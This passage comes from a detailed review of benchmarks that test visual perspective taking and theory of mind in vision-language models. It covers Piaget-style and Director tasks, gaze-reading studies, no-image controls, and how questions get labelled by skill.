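*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to locations. Judging whether something is in front of or behind a person is level 1, because an observer only has to follow the person's line of sight. Judging whether it is on the person's left or right is level 2 if the observer and the person face different ways. Adults make level-1 judgments quickly, but they take longer to make level-2 judgments the more the other person's viewpoint differs from their own.

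Both levels concern what a person sees, which can differ from what they know. Suppose a photograph shows Maya on the far side of a table. A card with a large 6 on it lies flat between her and the camera, and a cereal box blocks her view of a mug. According to the accompanying text, she put the mug there herself.

| Ability | Question | Correct answer | Most useful distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Which object on the table can't Maya see? | The mug | None, she can see them all |
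| Level 2 | What number does Maya see on the card? | 9 | 6 |
| Knowledge | Does Maya know that there is a mug on the table? | Yes, because she put it there | No, because she can't see it |

The first two distractors are egocentric errors, while the third confuses seeing with knowing. Only the knowledge question needs the text.

The first two answers follow from geometry. A straight line from Maya's eyes to the mug passes through the cereal box, and a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Answer keys for such questions are unusually reliable because nobody has to interpret a facial expression. In *Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025), three research assistants answered every question independently and agreed more than 99% of the time.

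This advantage shrinks with found photographs, because nobody has recorded where the objects and people were. Al Nazi and colleagues' perspective coordination questions have this problem. Geometry also can't show what Maya noticed, so question writers should ask what she can see rather than what she has seen.

### The three-mountain task

The best-known test of level 2 comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. A child walks around a model of three mountains, one with snow, one with a red cross and one with a hut. Another person or a doll then faces the model from a different side, and the child picks the photograph that shows the view from there. Four-year-olds typically pick their own view. Six-year-olds begin to recognize that the views differ, and children of seven or eight reliably choose correctly.

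Critics argued that the task was needlessly difficult. In 1975, Martin Hughes asked children aged three and a half to five to hide a doll from two toy policemen, and 90% succeeded. He thought his task made more sense to them. But hiding a doll requires only level 1 perspective-taking, so his result doesn't contradict Piaget's. Helen Borke's version from the same year is more comparable to Piaget's. She asked children how a toy farm looked to Grover, the Sesame Street character, and even three-year-olds did well.

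Gao and colleagues adapted the three-mountain task for PerspectBench, replacing the mountains with groups of three or four cans and using a doll as the other viewer. None of the 37 models they tested scored above chance (about 29%) on the 241 items, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers note that the scores were well below chance, whereas a model that couldn't make out the cans should score close to chance. They conclude that the models, like young children, answered from their own viewpoint. That is plausible, but low scores alone don't show which wrong answers the models chose.

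*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlipSet, a benchmark in which each wrong option represents a different kind of error. A toy monkey sits opposite the camera, with a printed card between them. If the card reads "81" to the camera, the options are 18 (correct), 81 (the camera's view), 78 (similar to the correct answer) and 87 (unrelated). The benchmark has 28 such strings, each with the options in 12 different orders. Across 103 models, 76% of answers gave the camera's view and 9% were correct. The best model answered 34% correctly.

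FlipSet's geometry may be wrong, however. Wang and colleagues write that the card is upright on the floor and that the monkey faces its back, so the monkey would see the back of the card. The answer 18 is right only if the card lies flat. A test builder can catch such mistakes by also taking a photograph from the other viewer's position and using it as the answer key.

Another weakness of testing only the view from the opposite side is that a model can often answer correctly by applying a simple rule, such as swapping left and right. Prunty and colleagues therefore tested the full range of angles. Their pictures show a room from above, with a person and a symbol such as a 6 on the floor. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly named the symbol the person saw in 82% of cases when the person's viewpoint was within 45 degrees of its own, but in 7% when the viewpoints were nearly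 opposite.

Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, did better when the viewpoints were the same or opposite than at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues take this as a sign of a mirroring rule. A good level-2 test should therefore include people turned 60 or 120 degrees from the camera. When a question asked what symbol the person saw on a particular side, o3's score fell from 77% at the smallest angles to 31% at the largest.

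### Seven questions about one scene

Góral and colleagues photographed LEGO figures to find out which step of perspective-taking models get wrong. Each picture shows one figure and one object. They combined nine figure-object pairs with four positions, two directions for the figure to face and two camera angles, which gives 144 scenes. They asked the models seven open-ended questions about each scene, in separate conversations.

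| Question (shortened) | Ability | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects are there besides figures? | Scene understanding | 100% | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| How many figures are there? | Scene understanding | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Are the figure and the object on the same surface? | Scene understanding | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |
| In which compass direction from the figure is the object? | Spatial reasoning | 98.6% | 89.9% | 97.2% |
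| In which compass direction is the figure facing? | Spatial reasoning | 72.9% | 55.6% | 46.5% |
| Does the figure see the object? | Level 1 | 87.5% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Where is the object from the figure's perspective? | Level 2 | 59.0% | 35.1% | 37.5% |

Guessing would give 50% on the sixth question and about 32% on the seventh. Of the nine models, only GPT-4o scored far above chance on both. All nine were released in 2024 or 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

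Models often got the figure's direction wrong, which could explain their errors on the sixth question. To test this, the team repeated that question and told the models which way the figure was facing. The scores barely improved, so these models also had trouble combining the two directions, even when one was given and they could usually work out the other.

The seventh question is labelled level 2, but a model can get a perfect score without distinguishing the figure's left from its right. The object is always in front of the figure or behind it, and the answer key includes left or right only as an addition, such as "front, left". The score is the share of directions in the model's answer that are correct, so "front" alone earns full marks for that scene. The object is in front in half of the scenes and visible in half, so the sixth and seventh questions appear to depend on the same fact.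 To require level 2, question writers should place the object directly to one side of the figure or offer only "left" and "right" as answers.

Claude 3 Sonnet, another of the nine, responded in 39 of the 144 scenes that a toy can't see, although the question included an instruction to assume that the figure could. Using a person instead of a toy avoids this problem.

### Where is she looking?

To answer a level-1 question about a person, a model has to tell which way the person is looking. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, tested this with photographs of someone at a table looking at one of two to four objects. They gave 900 photographs to 111 models, and 94 of the models did no better than guessing, which would get about 42% right. The 59 human participants got 89% right.

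For the main study, the team took another 1,360 photographs. In some of them, the actor kept his head pointed at one object while his eyes moved to others. Two of the five general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B, chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at. When the actor held his head naturally, GPT-5.2 got 64% right with two objects, 46% with three and 31% with four, which is only 6 to 14 points above guessing.

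Low resolution doesn't explain the gap, since people did well with images of the same size and GPT-5.2 didn't improve with larger ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training data contains too few pictures in which the head and eyes point in different directions. In support of this, further training on their photographs raised the accuracy on such cases of GazeLLE, a specialized gaze model, from 16% to 34%. The photographs show only three people in total, so the exact figures might change with other faces.

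If a model misreads someone's gaze, it will fail a question about what they can see, even if it is capable of perspective-taking. Unless an item is meant to test gaze, the person's head and body should point the same way as their eyes. The benchmark should also include a control question about which way the person is facing.

### The Director Task

In everyday life, people use perspective-taking mostly to understand each other, and seldom have to describe what someone else sees. The Director Task, published by Boaz Keysar and his colleagues in 2000, tests this use. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which the director can't see into. The participant knows that the game includes only objects they can both see. If the director asks for "the small candle" and the smallest one is in a blocked slot, the director must mean a candle they can both see,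 but adults still sometimes reach for the hidden one.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* gave a simplified version to nine leading models. Each of its twelve computer-rendered scenes has three colored blocks, and a partition hides one of them from the director. If the largest block is hidden and the director says "move the largest block to the right", the model should choose the medium block. One prompt asked which blocks the director could see, another asked which block to move, and a third asked both questions in that order. The table gives the number of scenes out of twelve, after combining three runs.

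| Model | Reports the director's view correctly | Moves the right block | Moves the block only the model can see | Moves the right block when asked about visibility first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
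| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 77.8% | 59.3% |

Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the 13 correct moves across all nine models. The other eight models together made one correct move in 96 attempts, although guessing among three blocks would have given about 32. Their errors were mostly egocentric.

Asking about visibility first raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%, but it helped some models far more than others. The paper attributes the improvement in several models to reasoning, but its only evidence is the two-question prompt. It didn't compare the models with and without a longer chain of reasoning.

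The researchers also checked for simpler explanations on seven of the models. In one control they removed the partition, and in another they moved the director to the model's side of the table. In both, the right answer was the largest or smallest block in the model's view, and every model got at least 11 of 12 right. These results show that the models could see the blocks and understood the instruction, but not that they considered the director, because a model that always answers from its own view would pass both controls.

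Adding a fourth block made almost no difference. Six of the seven models made the same number of correct moves as before, and Grok 4.3 went from none to three. The researchers conclude that the difficulty doesn't come from tracking too many objects.

Twelve scenes are enough to show that most of these models were bad at the task, but not enough to rank them. A model with a true success rate of 20% would get all twelve wrong about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The difference between Qwen's 8 and Claude Sonnet's 10 in the last column could easily be luck.

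### The same question can have the opposite effect

Some of the same researchers soon found that asking about visibility can also make models perform worse. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 160 rendered scenes in which the largest block is always the one hidden from the director, and asked each question five times per scene. For six GPT models, first asking which blocks the director could see raised the share of hidden-block choices by 12 to 88 percentage points. First asking how many blocks were on the table hardly changed that share, so the effect doesn't come from just answering another question first.

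Both studies tested GPT-5.5. In the first, it moved the right block only when the prompt asked about visibility beforehand. In the second, it chose the hidden block in at most 7% of its replies even without that question. Guo and colleagues note that the two studies used different labels, scenes and wording, and that their data can't show which difference matters. Another cause could be that the models reasoned before answering in the second study but not in the first.

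The researchers think the first question changes how a model understands the second. After a question about the director's view, "Which number will you move?" can sound like a question about the model's own view. Changing it to "Which number does the director want you to move?" lowered hidden-block choices by 12 to 76 points. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning also fits this explanation, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. In 318 of the 334 cases where the model chose the hidden block after the visibility question, it treated the block in its reasoning as one the director couldn't see.

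One extra sentence nearly removed the problem by stating that the director doesn't know about the blocks they can't see and refers only to blocks they can see. With that sentence added, fewer than 1% of replies reported the director's view correctly but still chose a hidden block.

The sentence also exposed a flaw in the design. The blocks had numbers painted on them, and in most of their remaining errors, the six GPT models chose the visible block with the largest *number*. Letters would have been safer labels. Size can also be ambiguous, because a nearby block can look larger than a bigger one farther away.

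Newer models may no longer make this mistake. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even when asked the visibility question without the extra sentence.

### Comparing models with people

*Cross-Task Dissociation* also compared its nine models with published results for people. For the Director Task, it compared the gap between reporting the director's view correctly and acting on it. The models' average gap was 59 percentage points, compared with about 44 for typical adults, 34 for autistic adults, and between 59 and 72 for children and teenagers, with the largest at ages seven to nine.

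The gap between a model's accuracy at reporting what the director can see and its accuracy at moving the right block is a poor measure of skill. Kimi K2.6 never moved the right block, but its gap of 42 points is very close to that of typical adults. Its gap is small only because it was also bad at reporting what the director could see. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, so its gap is zero, which is closer to that of autistic adults than to that of typical adults.

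The other half of the study used the Frith-Happé animations, silent clips in which two triangles move around. In some clips, one triangle seems to coax, mock or deceive the other. In others, one chases or follows the other, or both drift at random. People describe what happens, and raters score how much intention the description attributes to the triangles (0 to 5) and how well it fits the clip (0 to 3). The models received twelve clips, each as a single image with sixteen numbered frames, and three other language models scored their descriptions.

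| Clips that suggest mental states | Intention (0–5) | Fit (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Average of the nine models | 2.3 | 0.9 |

On one task, all nine models were closer to the autistic adults than to the typical adults. On the Director Task, eight were closer to the typical adults, and the exception was Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had a gap of zero.

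The people watched films and were scored by human raters, whereas the models saw still frames and were scored automatically. The comparisons therefore do not show that the models think like autistic people, and the researchers say they are not diagnoses. When four of the models were given the frames in reverse order, their scores hardly changed. These models were apparently not using the direction of movement, which people need to tell who is following whom.

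The models' rankings on the two tasks were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.19), although nine models are too few to measure this precisely. The score from a benchmark that tests only one of these skills therefore shouldn't be reported as a general theory-of-mind score.

### Perspective-taking in a simulated home

*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines perspective-taking with questions about knowledge and cooperation. Its 1,172 questions, of 14 types, are set in a household simulator. The model sees the home from one agent's viewpoint and answers questions about another agent. Software computes the answers from the positions of objects, the agents' movements and what each agent could see.

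The benchmark divides its tasks into three groups, called L0, L1 and L2. Both levels of perspective-taking belong to L0, which has six tasks, so the labels L1 and L2 do not refer to those levels. The table sorts the six tasks by the usual definitions of the two levels and adds one task about knowledge. In the table, the models answer directly.

| What the model has to find | Ability | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
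|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object the agent can see | Level 1 | 82% | 75% | 53% | 59% |
| The one hidden object, or the one visible object | Level 1 | 71% | 65% | 48% | 45% |
| The object the agent could never see at any moment | Level 1 | 63% | 57% | 43% | 41% |
| The picture that shows the agent's view | Level 2 | 65% | 53% | 42% | 36% |
| The agent's view among mirrored or turned versions | Level 2 | 84% | 77% | 56% | 34% |
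| The moment at which the agent had a given view | Level 2 | 81% | 77% | 60% | 42% |
| What the agent has seen or remembers | Knowledge | 42% | 61% | 36% | 26% |

All four models scored above chance, which is 25% on the first six tasks, but perspective-taking in a furnished room is still difficult for even the best of them. The three strongest models did slightly better on the level-2 tasks than on the level-1 tasks, by 3 to 4 points on average, which is the opposite of what one would expect from children. This may be because the level-2 tasks involve matching pictures, and a model can sometimes use a landmark to rule one out without working out what anyone sees.

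The knowledge questions show why seeing and knowing need separate scores. In one kind of item, two identical bottles stand in different places, and the other agent sees one arrive somewhere new but doesn't see where it came from, so the agent can't know which bottle it is. GPT-6 Astra got 23% of the questions about revising beliefs right, compared with 75% of those about which object the agent can see.

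### Are the failures spatial or social?

A model that gets a perspective-taking question wrong may have misjudged the layout or ignored the other person. The best evidence on current models comes from an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who replaced GPT-6 Astra's videos with written records of where everything was and what each agent did, and added the records to the pictures in tasks with still images. The model's accuracy on 280 questions rose from 61% to 87%, and on the six perspective-taking tasks it reached 85–100%. The records didn't include what the other agent could see, so the model still had to work that out. Most of its errors on those six tasks therefore came from misreading the layout in the images.

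Even with the records, the model got only 45% of the questions about revising beliefs right. In nine of fourteen cases where the other agent couldn't know where an object was, the model attributed a definite belief to that agent. These errors are about what the other agent knows, not the layout of the room.

Older models had trouble even without images. Prunty and colleagues ran a Director Task with a four-by-four grid, shown either as a picture or as a text diagram. Scores were higher with text, but the same conditions were difficult in both formats. On items that identified an object by its position, o3's accuracy fell from 97% when the director could see every matching object to 37% when one of them was hidden. The prompt said that the director wanted an item they could see, so an unclear request can't fully explain this drop, although it might in the study by Guo and colleagues.

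Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two components with 24 of their models. The models were right 90% of the time about whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's. When asked to rotate the text, with no monkey involved, they scored 26%, about the same as guessing, and they scored 10% on the full question. So most of these models already had trouble with rotation alone.

But some models could rotate the text much better than they could answer for the monkey. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on the first task and 51% on the second. Combining these abilities should have given it about 51% on the full question, but it scored 34%. Wang and colleagues call this a failure to integrate social and spatial skills. The lower score could also arise because the rotation prompt states what to do, while the question about the monkey requires the model to work out that rotation is needed.

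A model can give the same wrong answer because it misread the picture, failed to rotate it, overlooked the other person or misunderstood the request. A test builder can tell these causes apart by adding an item that asks where the objects are, one that asks for the rotation without a person, and one that asks what the person can see. The builder should also word the request in at least two ways. Each item needs its own conversation, because asking about visibility first changed some models' choices by as much as 88 points.

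## Checking that a question needs its image

A model that guesses the right answer from a question's wording gets the same credit as one that uses the image. To find out how often this happens, researchers run a no-image control, in which the model answers the same questions again with the images removed.

### Reading a no-image score

A no-image score means little until it is compared with the chance score and with the model's score when it has the images. If *c* is the chance score, *b* the score without images and *s* the score with them, the share of the above-chance score that survives is

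(*b* − *c*) / (*s* − *c*)

A result near 0 means the model's success depended on the images, and a result near 1 means the images added almost nothing. If a model gets 80% on two-option questions with the images and 50% without, it keeps more than 60% of its raw score, but the surviving share is 0 because guessing also gives 50%. On the two-option questions in *HumanVQA* (2026), models' scores fell from 57–94% with images to 49–60% without, which is close to guessing.

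Random guesses at open-ended questions are almost never correct. The models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the images and 5–9% without them. Questions about social situations can also be hard to answer without the visual input. In *SIV-Bench* (2025), which uses videos of social interaction, five models scored close to chance when given only the question and its five options.

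The wording of the prompt affects the result. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without images, either removing the image without comment or telling the model that it was missing and asking it to guess. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told the image was missing. A builder should therefore keep the original prompt when removing the image, because otherwise the control will make the questions look more dependent on their images than they are.

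Refusals have the same effect if a script marks them as wrong, so they need to be counted separately. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images.

### CulturalToM-VQA without its images

Al Nazi and colleagues ran the control on three of their ten models, all from the Qwen family.

| Source of the photographs | Qwen-VL-Chat, no image | With image | Qwen2-VL-7B, no image | With image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no image | With image |
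|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalVQA | 39.8% | 60.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| CVQA | 39.1% | 61.7% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| FindingEmo | 37.3% | 55.9% | 90.5% | 91.9% | 90.5% | 92.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL kept at least 96% of its above-chance score on every source. Weighting the sources by their number of photographs gives about 92.2% without images and 93.8% with them, a net difference of roughly 85 questions out of 5,095. (The with-image figures for this model match its run with reshuffled options, but the original order gives nearly the same result.)

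These figures also put an upper limit on the share of questions that needed their image. If Qwen2.5-VL guessed 25% of those questions correctly and got every other question right, the limit is about 10% of the benchmark. If it could guess half of them correctly from the tone of the options, the limit rises to about 16%.

The older Qwen-VL-Chat relied on the images much more. Al Nazi and colleagues call its 39% score without them near-random, but this overstates how much the questions need their images. The score is far above chance, since the standard deviation for random guessing is only 1.3 points even on the smallest source, which has roughly 1,070 questions.

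Other benchmarks have this problem, though usually less severely. The worst of those checked in *MMGist* (2026) was AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Text-only models answered 66.7% of them correctly.

### Looking for the cause

Al Nazi and colleagues first tested whether particular words reveal the answer. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to predict which of the four positions held the correct answer. It scored 23–26%, so they concluded that word cues don't explain the models' success.

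However, this classifier would have scored about 25% even if every item contained such cues, because its input was a single unordered collection of words from all four shuffled options. If every correct option contained the word "together", that word would appear in every input, but without any information about which option it came from.

A better test scores each option separately. Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) did this in *DeSIQ* with Social-IQ, a benchmark about videos of social interaction. They trained T5-small, a small language model, on the answer options alone. It then picked the right option out of four every time, without the video or even the question. When they replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other videos, its score dropped to 34%. But a version of the model that read the question together with the options still got 62% without the video, probably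 because many of the borrowed answers didn't fit the question.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, offer a more general test. They train a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until they have tested every question. If training raises the score, the benchmark contains patterns in its text that a model can learn. Training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates. It added nothing on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge. This test would suit CulturalToM-VQA if all the questions about a photograph stay in the same fifth.

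The second possible shortcut was picking the most pleasant answer. Al Nazi and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to find the most positive option in each item. Always choosing that option would score 56% on the CulturalVQA photographs, 55% on CVQA and 46% on FindingEmo, about twice the chance score. They think these scores are high partly because they excluded offensive and stereotypical content.

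They write that this bias explains a substantial part of the no-image performance, about 56%. That overstates its role. The most positive option is wrong for about 44% of the questions on the CulturalVQA photographs. Without images, Qwen2.5-VL got only 5.4% of all the CulturalVQA questions wrong. Even if all those errors fell within the 44%, it still got about 88% of those questions right, so it must have used something besides how positive the options were.

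The models also chose the most positive option far more often than 25% of the time, but a model that made no mistakes would do the same, because that option was often the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL chose it for 56% of the questions about the CulturalVQA photographs, about as often as that option was correct.

The errors are better evidence of a bias. When Qwen2.5-VL was wrong on these photographs and the correct answer was not the most positive option, it chose the most positive distractor 56% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if errors were random. There were a few dozen such errors at most, and the 95% interval for the excess runs from 6 to 39 percentage points. On the CVQA photographs, the same model showed no clear preference. The paper suggests safety training as the cause, but it didn't compare models before and after such training.

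Al Nazi and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to general knowledge of social situations. That is plausible, but telltale wording could also explain it, because their word test could not have detected such wording.

### The children's shared feeling

These causes are hard to separate in the item about the group of children. Its question refers to the children's expressions and gestures, yet all three Qwen models chose "happiness together" without the photograph.

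A model could choose the correct answer without the image by picking the only pleasant option. It could also rely on the fact that people tend to photograph children who are enjoying themselves. Or it could use the wording, since the question asks about a *shared* feeling and only one option contains the word "together". A test builder could check these explanations by removing "together" from the correct option, then adding a second cheerful feeling as a distractor, and running the item without its image after each change.

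Human annotators marked this item as unanswerable without the image. Comparing them with the models is a little unfair to the models, because the standard prompt told the models to reply with an option letter. People who had to pick a letter might well have chosen happiness too. But letting models abstain may not change much. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), none of the four models ever chose an explicit "unknown" option when the image was missing.

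The best fix is to add a second photograph in which the children look disappointed, as with the two versions of Dana's dessert. A model that ignores the pictures can then get at most one right.

### What the image-necessity ratings measure

The two raters who assessed the sample of 533 questions also judged whether each one needed its image. They gave the same judgment on 76.7% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.62. Agreement alone doesn't show that the questions need their images, because two raters who marked every image as unnecessary would agree 100% of the time. Al Nazi and colleagues take the agreement as confirmation that the questions test visual reasoning, but they don't report how many questions the raters thought needed the image.

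An agreement rate of 76.7% and a kappa of 0.62 imply a chance agreement of (0.767 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 39%. If the raters had made a yes-or-no judgment and agreed this often, their chance agreement would have been at least 47%. So unless one figure is a misprint, the raters probably had three or more answers to choose from, such as "needed", "helpful" and "not needed". If both raters used "needed" equally often, they can't have used it for more than about 62% of the questions, because that alone would produce a chance agreement of 39% (0.62²).

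### Does the image only need to set the scene?

Al Nazi and colleagues reply that, for many of the questions, they didn't intend the image to be the only source of information. They say the image places the interaction in a cultural setting, and that understanding other people often involves combining what we see with common knowledge. This is a reasonable account of everyday theory of mind, but it fits poorly with their appendix, where they state that mental state attribution in the benchmark "strictly necessitates visual processing".

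If the image sets the scene, it should still help a model answer. Adding the image raised Qwen-VL-Chat's scores by 19 to 23 points, so the photographs contain useful information. But it raised the two newer models' scores by less than 2.5 points on every source. A high score from a model that gains so little from the image may reflect social knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model understood the people or the culture in the photograph.

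For benchmarks meant to measure more than background knowledge, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores for it. The no-image score can serve as this baseline, as long as the builders publish it next to the main score.

### CoMMET: separating the stories that need pictures

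CoMMET, the benchmark of illustrated stories by Chen and colleagues, separates stories that need a picture from those that don't. It is based on the Theory of Mind Booklet Task, a set of stories that psychologists use with children. Of its 591 stories, which come with 1,976 questions, 399 can be answered from the text alone and 192 require the picture. In one story that requires it, Leo wants the rubber duck with sunglasses, and the model has to describe where that duck is in the row.

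Each story is told over several turns, and the model answers in its own words. In one of the hardest stories, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot. She doesn't hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys him a robot and apologizes that the shop didn't have the toy he asked for. The last question is why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag. The model has to explain that he thought she meant the robot.

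One wrong answer fails the whole story. Stories have 3.3 questions on average, so a model that gets each question right 95% of the time would solve only about 84% of stories. The model gets hints after some wrong answers, but the story still counts as failed.

| | Stories complete in text, no pictures | The same stories with pictures | Stories that need the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.1% | 81.0% | 52.0% |
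| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2% | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.7% | 86.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.9% | 80.7% | 45.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.9% | 55.9% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 44.9% | 47.1% | 17.2% |

On the stories with complete text, adding pictures raised or lowered the models' scores by less than 4 points. Pictures also make little difference to the newer Qwen models' scores on CulturalToM-VQA.

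Everyone did worse on the stories that need the picture, but the gap doesn't measure picture reading alone, because the two groups contain different stories. Among the picture-dependent stories, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91% of those about non-literal communication but only 27% of those about intentions. Some questions in CoMMET offer two possible answers, such as "Sad or Fine?", so a model might get some of the picture-dependent stories right without the picture. Chen and colleagues didn't run these 192 stories without their pictures, so we don't know how many.

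The human scores come from eight volunteers who answered 36 stories each. Some overthought the stories, missed details or gave answers that were too short to count. The percentages are consistent with 26 correct answers out of 50 on the picture-dependent stories, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 points. Claude's 10-point lead on those stories could be due to chance, but its 17-point lead on the text-only stories is harder to explain by chance.

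To check Gemini 3.1 Pro as a grader, the team compared it with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on one model's answers to the stories with complete text. The three judges disagreed on 89 answers to "why" questions. Human experts agreed with Gemini on 82% of these, with GPT-5.4 on 55% and with Claude on 29%.

Of the roughly 567 pictures that the team had to revise, 243 had stray text, 137 had objects or people in the wrong place, 77 contradicted the story, 66 had duplicated objects or people, and 44 contained unintended clues. In a perspective-taking story, an object in the wrong place can change the correct answer. The no-image control cannot detect unintended clues, because removing the picture also removes the clue, so only inspecting the pictures can reveal them.

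### Deleting or rewriting weak questions

The quickest way to deal with guessable questions is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks.

The rule also deletes good questions. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would guess correctly on about 58% of the questions that need their image (1 − 0.75³). Applying the rule to CulturalToM-VQA with Qwen2.5-VL alone would leave about 400 questions. Many of these could have a wrong answer key, since a sensible guess would be marked wrong on those too. Testing each question several times with the options reordered, as the MoMentS platform did, reduces the effect of luck.

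Rewriting a question's options takes longer than deleting the question, but it keeps the benchmark's mix of skills. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which studied legal multiple-choice tests, found that questions screened against one model can still be guessable for the next. Builders should therefore repeat the screening with new models, whether they deleted the guessable questions or rewrote the options.

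### Five checks before release

1. Remove the image and keep the prompt the same. A score near chance means that the tested models need the image. If most of the above-chance score survives, the benchmark can't show that a model reads pictures. The builder should calculate this for each skill, because a good average can hide a skill whose questions are all guessable.

2. Swap in the wrong image, in two versions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares swaps that change the correct answer with swaps that don't. For the children's item, one replacement would show disappointed children and the other would show different happy children. A model that uses the picture should change its answer only for the first. The second is necessary because any mismatched picture can be disruptive: in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), models that rated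 words generally made larger errors with unrelated photographs than with no image.

3. Show only the options, without the question or the image. A score above chance means that the options give something away, so the builder should rewrite them. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), six models scored 39–49% this way. If the options-only score is at chance but the no-image score is high, the answer probably comes from the question's wording or from general knowledge. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, adds a variant that keeps the image and removes only the question. A high score there means that a model can find the answer by matching options to the picture, without knowing what the question is.

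4. Shuffle the options and run the test again. A large change in the score means that the model favors certain positions. A stable score rules this out, but not a preference for certain wording.

5. Give the questions to two groups of people, one with the images and one without, and make both choose an answer. This is more informative than asking raters whether an image seems necessary. If both groups do equally well, the image isn't needed. If people without the image are near chance but models without it score highly, the models are using knowledge or patterns that people miss, and reviewers are unlikely to find the cause by reading the questions.

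## Labelling each question with one skill: what is lost

Benchmark builders must sort the questions that pass these checks by skill before they can report a score for each skill. Most benchmarks give each question a single label, so a wrong answer counts against that skill even if the model failed at something else.

### How a question ends up with one label

Even a simple false-belief story involves several mental states. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) traces the links between them. By this account, Sally looks for her marble because she wants it, and she looks in the basket because she saw it there and believes it is still there. When she finds the basket empty, she is surprised and disappointed. The usual question asks only where she will look, so psychologists classify the story as a test of belief.

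Beaudoin and colleagues assigned most tests in ATOMS to one skill each. They put the story about the swapped drink under beliefs, although it also requires understanding desires and emotions. Another 25 of their 220 measures covered so many mental states that the team put them in a separate group. Such decisions do little harm in a review, where the label mainly helps readers find a test, but in a benchmark the label determines how people interpret the score.

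In CogToM, Tong and colleagues labelled each question with exactly one sub-ability. Every scene within a task has the same number of questions, with the same forms in the same order. This makes the labels consistent, but a question can still depend on abilities other than the one it is labelled with. The team also included five tasks that deliberately span several abilities, such as one that contrasts pretend play with a mistaken belief about what an object is.

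Chen and colleagues write that most CoMMET stories involve several mental states. They file each story under the dominant one, but report some combinations separately. Without pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 98% of the belief stories and all the desire stories, but only 57% of the stories that combine beliefs and desires. The percentages imply 105 belief stories and 21 combined ones. If the team had filed the combined stories under beliefs, Claude would have scored 91% on the whole category, which would have hidden its low score on the combined stories. People also found the combined stories harder and solved 25% of them, so Claude's low score doesn't prove that combining the two mental states causes the difficulty.

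CulturalToM-VQA gives each question one task and one level. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks overlap, and that a false-belief question may also require perspective coordination or emotion recognition. They still conclude that models struggle with false-belief reasoning, but the scores support only the weaker claim that models struggle with the questions given that label.

### Skills that contain other skills

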